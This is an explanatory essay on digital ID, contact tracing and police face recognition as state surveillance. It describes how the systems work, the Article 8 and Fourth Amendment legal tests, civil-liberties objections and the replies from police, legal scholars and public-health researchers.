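# Digital ID, contact tracing and face recognition as state surveillance: the civil-liberties case and the replies to it

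## How digital ID, contact tracing and face recognition identify people

A state can use digital ID, contact tracing and face recognition to establish who people are, whom they have met and where they have been. Digital ID is a state-issued or state-recognised credential or account that lets people electronically prove their identity or a single attribute, such as age. Contact tracing is the public-health practice of finding people whom an infected person may have infected. Face recognition software measures how similar two faces are, so that its operator can check a person's identity or search a database for a stranger's face.

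Identity papers and contact tracing are much older than computers, but smartphones changed the scale of both. Over the past decade, neural networks have made face recognition accurate enough for everyday police work. Many civil-liberties groups want states to give up these systems, arguing that they create a lasting power over people whom nobody suspects of anything. Governments, police forces, health researchers and development bodies reply that the systems catch offenders, slow epidemics and open services to people who lack papers. Others would permit them within strict legal and technical limits. Much of this argument depends on which records a system produces, who keeps them, and how easily someone can link them to other records.

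### Digital ID

Countries have built digital ID in different ways. The National Audit Office, in *Managing digital identity* (2026), describes it as an ecosystem of services with no single model. In Sweden, private companies, especially banks, provide it. The Danish government sets standards and leaves the underlying technology to banks, while India and Singapore issue identities themselves. The British government announced in July 2026 that it would not go ahead with a government-issued digital identity, but 275 private firms there already sell identity services such as right-to-work and right-to-rent checks.

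Digital ID systems follow much the same steps everywhere, and the *Digital Identity Model* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, sets them out. The first step is enrolment, when a person applies and hands over evidence, typically a passport or driving licence. The provider, which may be a ministry, a bank or a contractor, works out which unique person this is and checks that the evidence is genuine and the details are right. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of assurance for this stage, and the higher levels require stronger proof. After enrolment, the provider may hold document details, scans and sometimes a photograph of the applicant's face.

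The provider then opens an account in its register that holds the person's attributes (name, date of birth and so on) and a list of the devices or secrets they can use to prove the account is theirs. Designers must also decide whether to give each person one number for all purposes. If the tax office and the health service file people under the same number, anyone with access to both files can match them by looking up that number. If each sector uses its own number, matching requires a key that connects the two. The National Audit Office notes that some countries have introduced a single shared identifier and others have chosen not to.

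The person keeps the means of proving their identity, which may be a password, a code generator, or a cryptographic key on a phone that they unlock with a PIN or fingerprint. Under the NIST guidelines, a fingerprint or face cannot be the only proof, and the person must combine it with a physical device.

The last step is the check, and the system's architecture determines who learns about it. In the simplest arrangement, a person logs in directly to a service, which can record the visit. In a federated arrangement, the service sends the person to a separate identity provider, which confirms who they are and passes the answer back. Because the identity provider handles every login, it can build up a list of which services someone used and when. The newer arrangement is the wallet, an app that stores digital versions of documents. EU member states must offer their citizens wallets by the end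 of 2026. NIST calls the three parties the issuer, holder and verifier. For example, a state agency issues a licence to the phone, the holder presents it, and a bar or a bank verifies it. If the verifier can confirm the issuer's digital signature by itself, the issuer need not learn about the transaction, but it may if the verifier asks it whether the licence is still valid. The verifier can keep whatever the holder showed. Selective disclosure reduces how much that is, for instance by letting the holder prove they are over 18 without giving a birth date.

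After someone has proved who they are, each department must still match them to the right record in its own system, so using one login does not put all of a person's records in one file. The National Audit Office found that old software and inconsistent data make this matching hard in Britain. A digital ID makes records easier to join, but someone still has to decide to join them and do the work.

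### Contact tracing

In manual contact tracing, a health worker asks an infected person where they have been and with whom, then calls the people they name. This gives the health authority a case file of names, phone numbers, places and relationships. The method depends on the person's memory and willingness to talk, and they cannot name strangers they were near, such as a passenger who sat behind them on the bus.

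Authorities can use phone networks to trace contacts without interviewing anyone. A switched-on phone connects to nearby masts, and the network operator records which ones. An authority that obtains these records can reconstruct roughly where an infected person went and look for other phones in the same places. The phones' owners do not have to install or agree to anything. However, the records only place a phone within an area that may be a few hundred metres across in a city and several kilometres across in the countryside, so they are poor evidence that two people stood close enough to infect each other. In 2020 Israel assigned this kind of tracking to its domestic security service. South Korean investigators combined phone locations with card payments and security-camera footage.

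Venue check-ins record that a person visited a place. Visitors write their names in a book at the door or scan a code with a phone, and if an infected person was there, health authorities can warn the others. Scanning systems differ in where they store the record. Singapore's SafeEntry sent each check-in to a government server, whereas the app for England and Wales kept the list of venues on the user's phone.

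Bluetooth contact tracing records proximity but not location. Each phone broadcasts a changing random code over a few metres and stores the codes it receives. The software uses the strength and duration of the signal to estimate how close the phones were. When a user tests positive, a centralised system compares codes on an authority's server, so the authority can learn who met whom. In a decentralised system, each phone makes the comparison itself, and the authority may not learn who received a warning.

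### Face recognition

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in a picture, straightens it and shrinks it, often to a square 112 or 256 pixels a side, too small to show individual hairs or pores. The extractor, a neural network, turns those pixels into a list of numbers called the face template. Developers train it on many photographs of many people so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists despite differences in light, angle, expression and age.

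A template is still personal data. A skilled person can, with some difficulty, reconstruct an image from it that resembles the original face, and it can reveal other facts, such as sex. Templates also work only with the algorithm that made them. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, points out that a force that changes algorithms must generate new templates from the original images, which gives it a reason to keep them.

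The comparator computes a similarity score for two templates, for example by treating each as a point in a space of many dimensions and measuring the distance or angle between them. The National Academies warn against reading a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person, because each developer uses its own scale and no standard governs what the values mean. A low score is also ambiguous, since a blurred picture of the right person can score as low as a sharp picture of someone else.

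The operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives 0.6 as the threshold in some police live systems. The National Physical Laboratory tested another supplier's product in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). That product's scores are on an unrelated scale, but the results show how any threshold behaves. At a threshold of 2,010, 5 per cent of searches for people who were not in the database returned a match, a share known as the false positive identification rate. At 7,727, the software missed 5 per cent of the people who were in the database. In the useful range, between 3,052 and 3,981, it made neither mistake, though the photographs were mostly of good quality.

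Face recognition systems compare faces for two purposes. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a person is who they say they are by comparing their face with one stored record, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares an unknown face with many stored records to find out whose it is. The two can overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives the example of the Traveler Verification Service at American airports, which confirms travellers' identities through a one-to-many search of a database of existing photographs.

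A search against many faces is more likely to produce a false match than a one-to-one check. Suppose a single comparison of two different people has a probability *p* of producing a false match. Over *N* independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about *Np* while that figure is small. If *p* is one in a million, a one-to-one check almost never gives a false match, but a search against 10,000 faces gives one about 1 per cent of the time. Operators of large databases therefore need a stricter threshold, or a person to review the results. One accurate algorithm in the National Academies account searches 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so speed is no obstacle to large searches.

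### Three police uses

British police use face recognition in three ways, which the Home Office sets out in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

Retrospective facial recognition compares an existing image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, with custody photographs of people police have previously arrested. Investigators run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which according to POST holds over 16.5 million facial records. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, and officers judge whether any of them is the right person. The National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 candidates in its evaluation but noted that real lists may be shorter. According to the National Academies, operators in criminal investigations usually set no minimum similarity score. The software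 then returns a full list even when the person is not in the database, so the identification depends on the human reviewer.

Live facial recognition, by contrast, runs a very large number of searches against a comparatively small set of stored faces. The police compile a watchlist of people they are looking for and place cameras in a street. The software makes a template of each face it detects and compares it with the list. If a score passes the threshold, the software generates an alert, and an officer decides whether to approach the person. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, and by March 2026 POST counted 13 of their 43 forces as users.

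A watchlist can include people other than wanted suspects. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* mentions people under football banning orders and missing people at increased risk. It also tells forces to immediately and automatically delete the template of any passer-by who matches nobody on the list, and to delete false alerts within 31 days. The College's *Watchlist* page adds that forces should load the list no more than 24 hours before a deployment, so that it is current.

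In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and checks the picture against custody photographs on the spot. Liberty Investigates reports in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* that officers typically use it when someone refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one, and that forces say it can also help with people who are unconscious. As in a retrospective search, a person chooses which face to submit, whereas live recognition software processes everyone who walks past.

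### Joined records and function creep

A template, a Bluetooth code or a line in a phone mast log identifies someone only when it leads to a named record. Face recognition, as the National Academies put it, connects an image of a face to an identity or to a database entry. Contact tracing connects a phone or a visit to a person the authority can call, and digital ID connects an action, such as a login or a purchase, to an account. The power of all three therefore depends heavily on the records they connect to, and it grows when someone joins one database to another.

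The British state, for example, collects photographs to issue passports and keeps them for 80 years. The collection covers over 45 million people, most of whom have no custody photograph. Police cannot search it directly, but they can ask Home Office staff to do so. The Home Office explained in its consultation that published policy allows these searches only for serious crime, national security and the protection of life, and only after less intrusive methods have failed. The Home Office (2026) issued guidance to staff in July that covers the passport photographs and a second collection, the faces of people who have dealt with the immigration system. The change is in who may have these existing photographs searched, and it involves no new cameras or photographs.

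Such a change is usually called function creep, meaning the use of a system or its data for purposes other than those for which the state introduced it. The term is disapproving, but systems often expand, and people often call the result innovation. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) therefore tried to specify what is objectionable about function creep. Koops starts from the plain sense, expansion beyond the original purpose, and narrows it to a change in a system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like more of the same, but eventually the system becomes a different kind of thing. Police searches of passport photographs easily fit the plain definition. Whether they fit the narrower one depends on whether giving detectives access has turned the passport store into a different kind of system.

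### The legal test in Europe

The same legal test applies in European disputes about all three systems. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that interferes with private life must show a clear legal basis, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. EU law applies a similar test under its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. People can be affected without being suspects. The College of Policing advises police forces that live facial recognition engages Article 8 for everyone who passes the camera, not only people on the watchlist.

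A clear legal basis requires rules that people can find, that let them foresee roughly how officials will act, and that limit officials' discretion. The absence of a prohibition is not enough. The Home Office conceded that British practice was far from this ideal when it wrote that a resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed local policies to understand the basis for live facial recognition on their high street. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

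Legitimate aims include public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health, so states seldom lose on this point. Necessity is harder to show. The state must have a real need for the measure, and a court will ask whether a less intrusive one would have worked. The court then assesses proportionality by weighing what the measure achieves against the burden it places on the people it affects. The Home Office proposed several factors for this weighing, including the seriousness of the harm, the number of people whose data officers search, whether those people are suspects, and whether the state first collected the data for another purpose. Evidence about whether a system works is relevant to necessity and proportionality. A system that lacks a proper legal basis fails even if it works, so a court may strike it down without deciding whether it does.

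American courts applying the Fourth Amendment first ask whether the government carried out a "search" or "seizure" at all. A search usually means an intrusion on property or on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The amendment requires justification only for searches and seizures, which must be reasonable. This generally means that the government needs a warrant or a recognised exception to the warrant requirement.

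## The civil-liberties case against these systems

A system can help the police and still fail the European necessity test. Campaigners base much of their case on this distinction, and Liberty's *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics* (2026) says that necessity "is not the same thing as utility". Liberty, a British human rights organisation, wrote the document in reply to the Home Office consultation. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns on privacy, and Statewatch, which monitors policing and borders across Europe, also replied. In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) take similar positions. Together these groups make six main arguments, which rest on different facts and apply to some systems much better than others.

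### Searching people whom nobody suspects

British police generally cannot make people identify themselves without suspecting them of an offence. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* treats this as a fundamental principle of policing and argues that live facial recognition reverses it, because the cameras check everyone before an officer has a reason to suspect anyone. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* says the practice inverts the presumption of innocence.

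The argument has three premises: police should search a person only for a reason particular to that person, comparing a face with a watchlist is a search, and police have no such reason for nearly all the people who walk past. The second premise is the most open to dispute. The system does not identify a passer-by who matches nobody, and Liberty accepts that deleting that person's template immediately is good practice and wants the law to require it. For most passers-by, the scan is therefore much less intrusive than a demand for papers, so the argument relies heavily on how many faces police scan for each person they find and how carefully they choose whom to look for.

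Liberty has some evidence on how police choose the people on watchlists. Every live facial recognition deployment by London's Metropolitan Police in 2025 used a watchlist of between 14,919 and 16,883 people. The lists used in Woolwich and Wembley, on opposite sides of the city, were almost the same size. It is hard to see how the force could have tailored lists that large to a particular street.

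The same argument applies to retrospective searches of passport photographs, which cover most of the adult population. Liberty objects that people handed over these pictures to travel and had no reason to expect a "digital identity parade". The argument is less clear for custody photographs, which the police took for policing. But the Police National Database still holds pictures of people who were never charged, despite a 2012 High Court ruling that police could not keep such pictures indefinitely. Big Brother Watch puts the number of these photographs in the hundreds of thousands, while Liberty puts it in the millions.

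Digital ID raises the issue when everyone must prove their status so that the state can catch the few who lack it. Contact tracing is a weaker example. An authority that searches phone records for an infected person's contacts examines many uninvolved people, but it doesn't accuse them of anything.

### Anonymity in public

Almost nobody who sees a person in a crowd knows who that person is. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, defends a right to this obscurity. People in ordinary video are anonymous until somebody recognises them, whereas face recognition attaches names to the footage and lets the operator combine many sightings of one person into a detailed profile.

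Campaigners care most about protecting protest. Liberty points out that protesters usually oppose someone powerful, and often have good reasons not to give that person their names. *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) raises the same concern about worship. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups whose work Big Brother Watch cites, adds visits to doctors, lawyers and gay venues.

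This argument has two versions, which need different evidence. The first predicts a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities because somebody may be watching. Liberty cites a 2019 finding by the London Policing Ethics Panel that 38 per cent of 16- to 24-year-olds would avoid events where police used live face recognition, but what people tell a survey may differ from what they do. The second version holds that peaceful protesters are entitled to anonymity whether or not losing it would keep them at home. No study of behaviour could refute that claim, but it leaves open how much the entitlement should weigh against catching a violent offender.

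Phone-mast records can place a phone near a demonstration, so they threaten anonymity much as cameras do. A decentralised Bluetooth app threatens it far less because it records no locations. Critics of digital ID worry mostly about anonymity online. Big Brother Watch's *No2DigitalID* campaign warns that the British government's approach to restricting social media could make ID compulsory online in practice.

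### What a later government could do

In September 2025 the British government announced a digital ID that would be compulsory for right-to-work checks by 2029. Thirteen organisations opposed it in Statewatch's *Joint briefing on the “do not introduce digital ID cards” parliamentary petition* (2025). They argued that Parliament can remove any safeguard with an ordinary Act, while the system itself would far outlast the government that built it. People with nothing to hide now may therefore have reason to fear a later government. On this view, people should judge a system by what a worse government could do with it and give little weight to its builders' good intentions.

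The organisations could also cite Josh MacAlister, the children and families minister, who told an interviewer that the government was starting with right-to-work checks but that there were "loads of other applications". The official explainer mentioned welfare, childcare, banking and voting.

Big Brother Watch applies the same reasoning to face recognition law. It wants Parliament to name the crimes that justify live recognition. If the law required only that an offence carry a certain prison term, a later government could widen police use by raising sentences.

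This argument depends on the claims that systems tend to spread beyond their original purpose and that governments find them hard to dismantle. British evidence for the second claim is mixed. Big Brother Watch itself celebrates public resistance to wartime identity cards, to the Blair government's cards and to vaccine passports, and the government dropped the 2025 scheme in July 2026, before it had launched. Its supporters also need to explain how much risk a new system adds, since tax and vehicle registers would be useful to a tyrant too, and few campaigners want to abolish them.

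A later government inherits far more from a contact-tracing system that stores movements centrally than from an app that keeps contacts on each phone. In *Don't Use Face Recognition to Fight COVID*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made a similar distinction during the pandemic. They called for "disease surveillance, not a surveillance state", rejecting the use of face recognition against COVID but not public-health tracking as such.

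### Consent when refusal is costly

*The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2019) argues that consent cannot justify face recognition, although governments and companies often defend it by saying that people agree to it. People cannot judge the risks they are accepting, and those risks also fall on others. Northeastern Global News' *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?* reports Hartzog's view that one person's agreement endangers everyone's privacy. This is presumably because each acceptance helps make scanning normal for people who would have refused.

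Campaign groups more often make the simpler argument that a choice means little if refusing has serious consequences. A worker who must show a digital ID to take a job can decline only by giving up the job. Liberty says the same of a camera on the only route to a hospital, a school, a place of worship or a protest. People also cannot avoid a camera they have not heard of. British police forces often announce live face recognition deployments on social media on the morning they happen, and one such post from Croydon had 350 views two days later. Liberty proposes 14 days' notice, a central public register, and a clear rule that avoiding the cameras is not grounds for suspicion.

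In a letter to the US Department of Homeland Security, EPIC (2025) and 24 other organisations, including the ACLU and EFF, described how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers scan people's faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The people they scan cannot opt out.

The consent argument is weaker against police face recognition than against the other systems, because British forces do not claim that passers-by have agreed to it. As Big Brother Watch notes, they rely on general common law powers. The intrusion is more serious if nobody can easily avoid the cameras, but the police can still say it is necessary. The argument is stronger against a government that defends a digital ID or a tracing app as voluntary. Whether it is voluntary depends in practice on what happens to people who refuse. The 13 organisations therefore demanded that people keep the right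 to use a passport or driving licence instead of enrolling, and to prove who they are without any digital device.

### Errors and burdens

In February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who campaigns against knife crime, with someone on a watchlist. According to Big Brother Watch, officers held him for almost 30 minutes, asked for several identity documents, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused. Thompson had documents to show, spoke fluent English and later found lawyers. Civil-liberties groups argue that mistakes fall disproportionately on people who often have none of these advantages.

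The civil-liberties objections to face recognition concern whom officers choose to scan as well as mistaken matches. Big Brother Watch found that South Wales Police were almost four times as likely to use operator-initiated face recognition on non-white people as on white people. The force's policy allows a scan when someone cannot give their details, so people who speak little English, or whose age or mental capacity makes communication difficult, are more likely to be scanned.

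Contesting the result can be even harder. EPIC and its co-signatories cite reports that ICE officers may treat a face recognition match as conclusive proof of immigration status, even when other evidence contradicts it. With digital ID, the record itself may be wrong. Statewatch's joint briefing describes migrants with electronic visas who were stranded at airports or left without jobs because their records were faulty or inaccessible, and it cites a newspaper report of 76,000 corrupted Home Office records. A false warning from a contact tracing app is less serious, but it is hardest on people who lose wages by staying at home.

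The strength of this argument depends on how errors and checks are distributed across groups of people and how quickly a person can get a mistake corrected, and neither can be inferred from a low average error rate.

### Joined records

The 13 organisations feared that a single number for each person would let officials link medical records to benefit claims, criminal records and school histories. Each use of the ID might also leave an entry in a government database. People gave each piece of information to one office for one purpose, but an official who sees it all together learns things that no single office knew.

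Mobile Fortify is a handheld example of such a system. According to reports cited by EPIC and its co-signatories, an officer who scans a face can run a "Super Query" that returns data on people, vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms. The agency's own privacy analysis provides for keeping photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. The ACLU of Wisconsin summarizes the method as collecting data everywhere, storing it for a long time, and making it searchable from anywhere.

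The argument is weaker against a digital ID with separate numbers for each sector and no central log of logins. Designers have no such option with faces, because a face is the same in every database. Its owner also cannot replace it after a leak. Selinger and Hartzog argue that by searching across mugshots and driving licence photographs, American police are assembling something as dangerous as a national ID, though no legislature has created one. Big Brother Watch worries that if the state attached a photograph to every digital ID, an officer with a phone might be able to use face recognition to identify almost anyone and open their records.

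### If the software never made a mistake

Most of the campaigners' case would hold even if the software were perfect, though they often lead with wrongful stops and biased algorithms because these make vivid stories. EPIC and its co-signatories wrote that ICE's scanning would be "just as disturbing" if it were 100 per cent accurate. Selinger and Hartzog suspect that perfect accuracy might make things worse, since officials would find an infallible tool irresistible and use it more. They quote Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match. Williams said that, even if the software became accurate, police should not be able to turn up at the family's door because a camera had recorded his daughters at a protest.

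Perfect accuracy would remove the false matches and the corrupted visa records, but it would not change whom officers choose to scan or help people without smartphones. The objections about suspicionless searches, consent, later governments and linked records would still stand. The threat to anonymity would grow, because even a blurred picture of someone in a crowd would be enough to identify them.

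The civil-liberties objection can survive improvements in the software and still be outweighed. Better software finds more wanted people and wastes less of everyone else's time, and a proportionality test counts those benefits in favour of face recognition. This matters to anyone who would allow face recognition when the need is great enough, but much less to those who want a ban.

### Why Hartzog and Selinger want a ban

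Hartzog and Selinger have argued since the late 2010s that no set of rules can contain face recognition. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why. It starts from the fact that American courts decide what is private by asking what people reasonably expect. But expectations change with experience, and people who unlock a phone with their face, board a plane with it and see their children automatically tagged in summer-camp photographs come to expect scanning.

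Each of these uses is what the article calls a "nick", an intrusion with little or no immediate risk of harm. The law is poor at detecting nicks, though good at detecting sudden, serious intrusions, or "chops", because it focuses on harm to an identifiable person, treats a click on "I agree" as a waiver, and does not account for effects that build up slowly across a society. As nicks accumulate, people resign themselves to more, the legal threshold shifts accordingly, and the next, larger intrusion seems reasonable.

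Hartzog and colleagues argue that warrants and consent forms do not stop this process and may speed it up, because setting out how officials should carry out surveillance makes it seem legitimate. They conclude that society would end up worse off even if reformers won every warrant and consent rule they wanted. They therefore want a ban that holds however accustomed people have become to being watched. It would have no exception for emergencies, because they expect the exception to become routine. They concede that bans are inflexible and politically difficult, and that some of the banned uses might have done some good.

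Selinger and Hartzog compare faces with fingerprints to explain why face recognition warrants particular concern. A camera can capture many faces at once from a distance, without contact and without anyone noticing, and a person who covers their face attracts more suspicion than one who wears gloves. The databases also already exist, and at the time the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. A face can also reveal traits such as age and sex, whereas a fingerprint only establishes identity.

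This argument depends mostly on the empirical claim that people grow used to surveillance. In Britain, the joint briefing reports that public support for digital ID collapsed after the government announced its scheme, and nearly three million people signed a petition against it. That looks more like resistance than resignation, although the theory is about small, gradual intrusions and a compulsory national ID is a large one. The argument also has a logical problem. Legislators can repeal a ban, and if people really will come to tolerate anything, they may come to tolerate its repeal. Hartzog and Selinger's best answer is that a ban stops the everyday exposure that wears people down, which a warrant requirement does not.

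### What the groups demand

EFF calls government use of face recognition "simply too threatening" and wants legislators to ban it. EPIC has long campaigned for a ban and also backs a narrower bill. The bill would forbid immigration agencies to possess or use the technology, make them delete the data they hold and let affected people sue (EPIC, *Endorses New Bill to Ban ICE and CBP from Using Facial Recognition*).

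Of the British submissions, Statewatch's comes closest to Hartzog and Selinger's position. Statewatch writes that no legal framework "can ever really be adequate", calls for an immediate stop to police use of biometric technologies, and says live recognition must be illegal. But it allows that some uses might continue in very specific circumstances, and it lists what it would want if the government went ahead anyway, including an independent body with the power to refuse any live deployment.

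Big Brother Watch wants to ban live face recognition. It would still let detectives run retrospective searches of databases of known offenders for suspects in sexual, violent, terrorist and burglary offences, when less intrusive methods would not be enough. If Parliament refuses to ban live recognition, the group asks for at least the restrictions in the EU's AI Act of 2024.

Liberty's main proposal is close to that fallback. It would outlaw live recognition "by default", with exceptions modelled on the EU law. Police could search for particular missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or other independent authority would have to approve each deployment in advance. In an emergency, police could start without approval, but they would have to request it within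 24 hours and stop at once if the authority refused. Liberty would never allow face recognition at protests. For retrospective searches, it accepts a lower threshold of seriousness and concedes that independent approval of every search is not feasible.

Liberty and Big Brother Watch therefore differ less in practice than their language suggests. The deeper disagreement is about whether exceptions will stay rare. Liberty trusts a well-funded, independent regulator to enforce the limits, and says the whole framework depends on that regulator's strength. Statewatch considers the safeguards in the EU law vague and easy to get around, and warns Britain against copying them.

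## The case for using them

The governments, police forces and development bodies that defend these systems point to what happens without them. Offenders stay free because nobody can identify them, people without papers cannot open a bank account, and whole cities stay indoors during an epidemic because nobody knows who is infected. Defenders think campaigners such as Liberty and Statewatch, who start from the systems' effects on people nobody suspects, leave out these harms.

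### Finding wanted people

The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* describes a woman whom a stranger tried to attack after she got off a bus. Police used face-recognition software to match security-camera footage of the man to a 14-year-old custody photograph, and arrested him within 48 hours. He is now serving a life sentence. Without the software, detectives would have had to hope that somebody recognised him from the footage. In another case, officers used a face-recognition phone app to identify a missing 15-year-old who refused to say who he was, and took him to safety.

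London's police make a similar case for live recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the cameras have led to the arrest of more than 100 sex offenders and argues that they would "otherwise be free to cause harm". This claim about what would have happened without the cameras clearly holds for the man at the bus stop, but it is weaker for someone whose address the police know, since officers could knock on the door. The force's best answer is that the cameras save officers' time. A force with too few officers to look for everyone it wants will leave some people at large, so a quicker way of finding them does catch some who would have stayed free.

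### Bambauer's comparison with ordinary policing

Jane Bambauer, an American law professor, thinks that judging a method of investigation requires asking what the police would do instead. Her *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) makes this case for the "filtered dragnet", a search in which a computer goes through many people's data but gives the police no information until it is highly probable that one of them committed the crime, and then gives them only what is relevant to that crime. Searching a database for a robber's face can qualify, as can looking for someone already named in an arrest warrant.

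Bambauer compares such searches with existing police practices, including acting on a hunch, where an officer picks a person and then looks for evidence against them. In New York's stop-and-frisk programme, a substantial share of stops had a predictably low chance of finding contraband, even on the grounds the officers gave. Police have less control over whom a database search will name, and would find it harder to ignore a match to someone rich or well connected.

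Bambauer also compares face recognition with eyewitnesses, who reportedly make mistakes at least 20 per cent of the time in line-ups. The article puts the software's error rate below 1 per cent in ideal conditions and below 10 per cent in the field. These figures are hard to compare, because a line-up contains a handful of faces and a police database may contain millions. Bambauer has a better argument about correcting mistakes. Someone the software wrongly picks out may have phone records that place them in another state, whereas someone an informant wrongly accuses may have no such alibi. Bambauer had already argued in *Other People's Papers* that filtered searches can clear the wrongly accused.

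In the most detailed example, the FBI was looking for a bank robber in Virginia. It investigated the ex-boyfriend of a woman who had phoned in a false tip, then someone who owned the same kind of car as the robber, but neither lead identified the robber. Investigators then obtained anonymised location records from Google for 19 phones that had been near the bank, one of them the robber's. They ruled out 16 of the 18 innocent owners with one hour of data and the other two with a second hour, without learning their names or questioning them. Bambauer suspects that the two people investigated by traditional means had a much worse time.

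The last comparison is with unsolved crimes. American police clear about 42 per cent of reported violent crimes and under 15 per cent of reported property crimes. Criminologists consistently find that a higher chance of detection reduces crime, while longer sentences have little effect. Bambauer therefore calls outright bans irresponsible.

All this assumes that the new method replaces the old one. If a detective runs a photograph through face recognition instead of questioning everyone who fits a witness's description, fewer innocent people have to deal with the police. But a camera van on a high street replaces very little, because officers would never have checked everyone who walked past.

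The argument also depends on the filter working, and Bambauer concedes that most current practice falls short. Almost everyone on the ranked list from a British retrospective search had nothing to do with the crime, and a filtered dragnet would withhold their faces.

Bambauer also assumes that a scan does no real harm until a person sees the result. A federal appeals court, however, held that Baltimore's aerial camera programme was a search of all the city's residents, even though police could look at the 45 days of stored footage only when a violent crime had probably been caught on camera.

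Better detection is only good if the laws are good, and Bambauer thinks many American ones are not. Criminal codes are so broad that nearly everyone breaks some law, sentences are harsh, and police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue. People are safe now mainly because the state catches so few of them. If it caught more, officials could threaten almost anyone, a danger Bambauer calls tyranny. A state might use phone locations to prosecute women who seek abortions, or card payments to find people who bought guns across a state line. Bambauer wants courts to require even-handed searches and to allow arrest only for serious wrongdoing. American law does not impose these conditions, so the argument supports a reformed American system better than the current one.

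### Legal identity, fraud and illegal working

Banks have to know whose accounts they are opening, election officials have to check that voters are registered, and benefits offices have to avoid paying the same person twice. Someone who cannot prove who they are may therefore be unable to open an account, vote or claim benefits. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted Sustainable Development Goal target 16.9, which is to "provide legal identity for all, including birth registration" by 2030.

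Development bodies see digital ID as a way to reach that target. Someone whose birth was never registered has no documents to show at enrolment, but an authority can take their fingerprints or photograph, check that they have not already enrolled, and issue a credential they can use from then on. A state record of identity can protect people who lack papers, for instance when they have to prove their age or claim an inheritance.

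However, the target doesn't mention digital systems, and a paper birth certificate would count towards it. The argument shows that states should register everyone, but it supports digital ID only where that is the cheaper or more reliable way to do so. It doesn't justify using one number for every purpose or recording each login. It is also weaker in countries like Britain, where most adults already have a passport.

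When the British government announced its digital ID in 2025, its main argument was that the ID would curb illegal working. An employer who hires people with no right to work can pay them less than the minimum wage, because they are afraid to complain, and can undercut competitors who obey the law. Identity fraud also has victims, such as the person who must dispute a loan that a stranger took out in their name. A digitally signed credential is harder to forge than a photocopied passport, so it should help banks and honest employers who are deceived by false documents. It will do little about employers who knowingly hire people with no right to work and never check their documents.

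### Tracing in place of lockdown

In an epidemic, the alternative to tracing infected people's contacts may be to restrict everyone. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues argued in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (2020) that people with COVID-19 often infected others before showing symptoms, too quickly for health workers to trace contacts by telephone. An app that warned contacts immediately might be fast enough.

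If a city of a million people has 500 new cases and each infected person has had 20 close contacts, quarantining all the contacts confines at most 10,000 people, or 1 per cent of the city, while a stay-at-home order confines everyone. Lockdowns restrict liberty far more than a phone app does, so people who care about civil liberties have good reason to want tracing to work.

Contact tracing might not work well enough. A Bluetooth app records a contact only if both people use it, so if half the population installs it at random, it covers only about a quarter of contacts. The government must also lift restrictions when tracing succeeds, or people end up with both tracing and restrictions. And since a decentralised app can send the same warnings, the case for tracing does not by itself justify giving an authority a list of who met whom.

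### "Nothing to hide"

Many people think that only wrongdoers need to worry about surveillance. As Solove (2007) describes the argument in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, surveillance threatens privacy only if it uncovers something unlawful, which nobody has a legitimate claim to keep private.

In a more careful version of the argument, defenders of live face recognition can grant that innocent people have private lives worth protecting but argue that the cameras reveal nothing about them. If police delete unmatched templates at once, no officer learns a passer-by's name and no record remains to misuse later. Innocent people therefore lose almost nothing, while the public gets any benefit of finding the people on the watchlist. Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, argued similarly in 2005 that a computer sifting through intercepted messages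 does not invade anyone's privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being.

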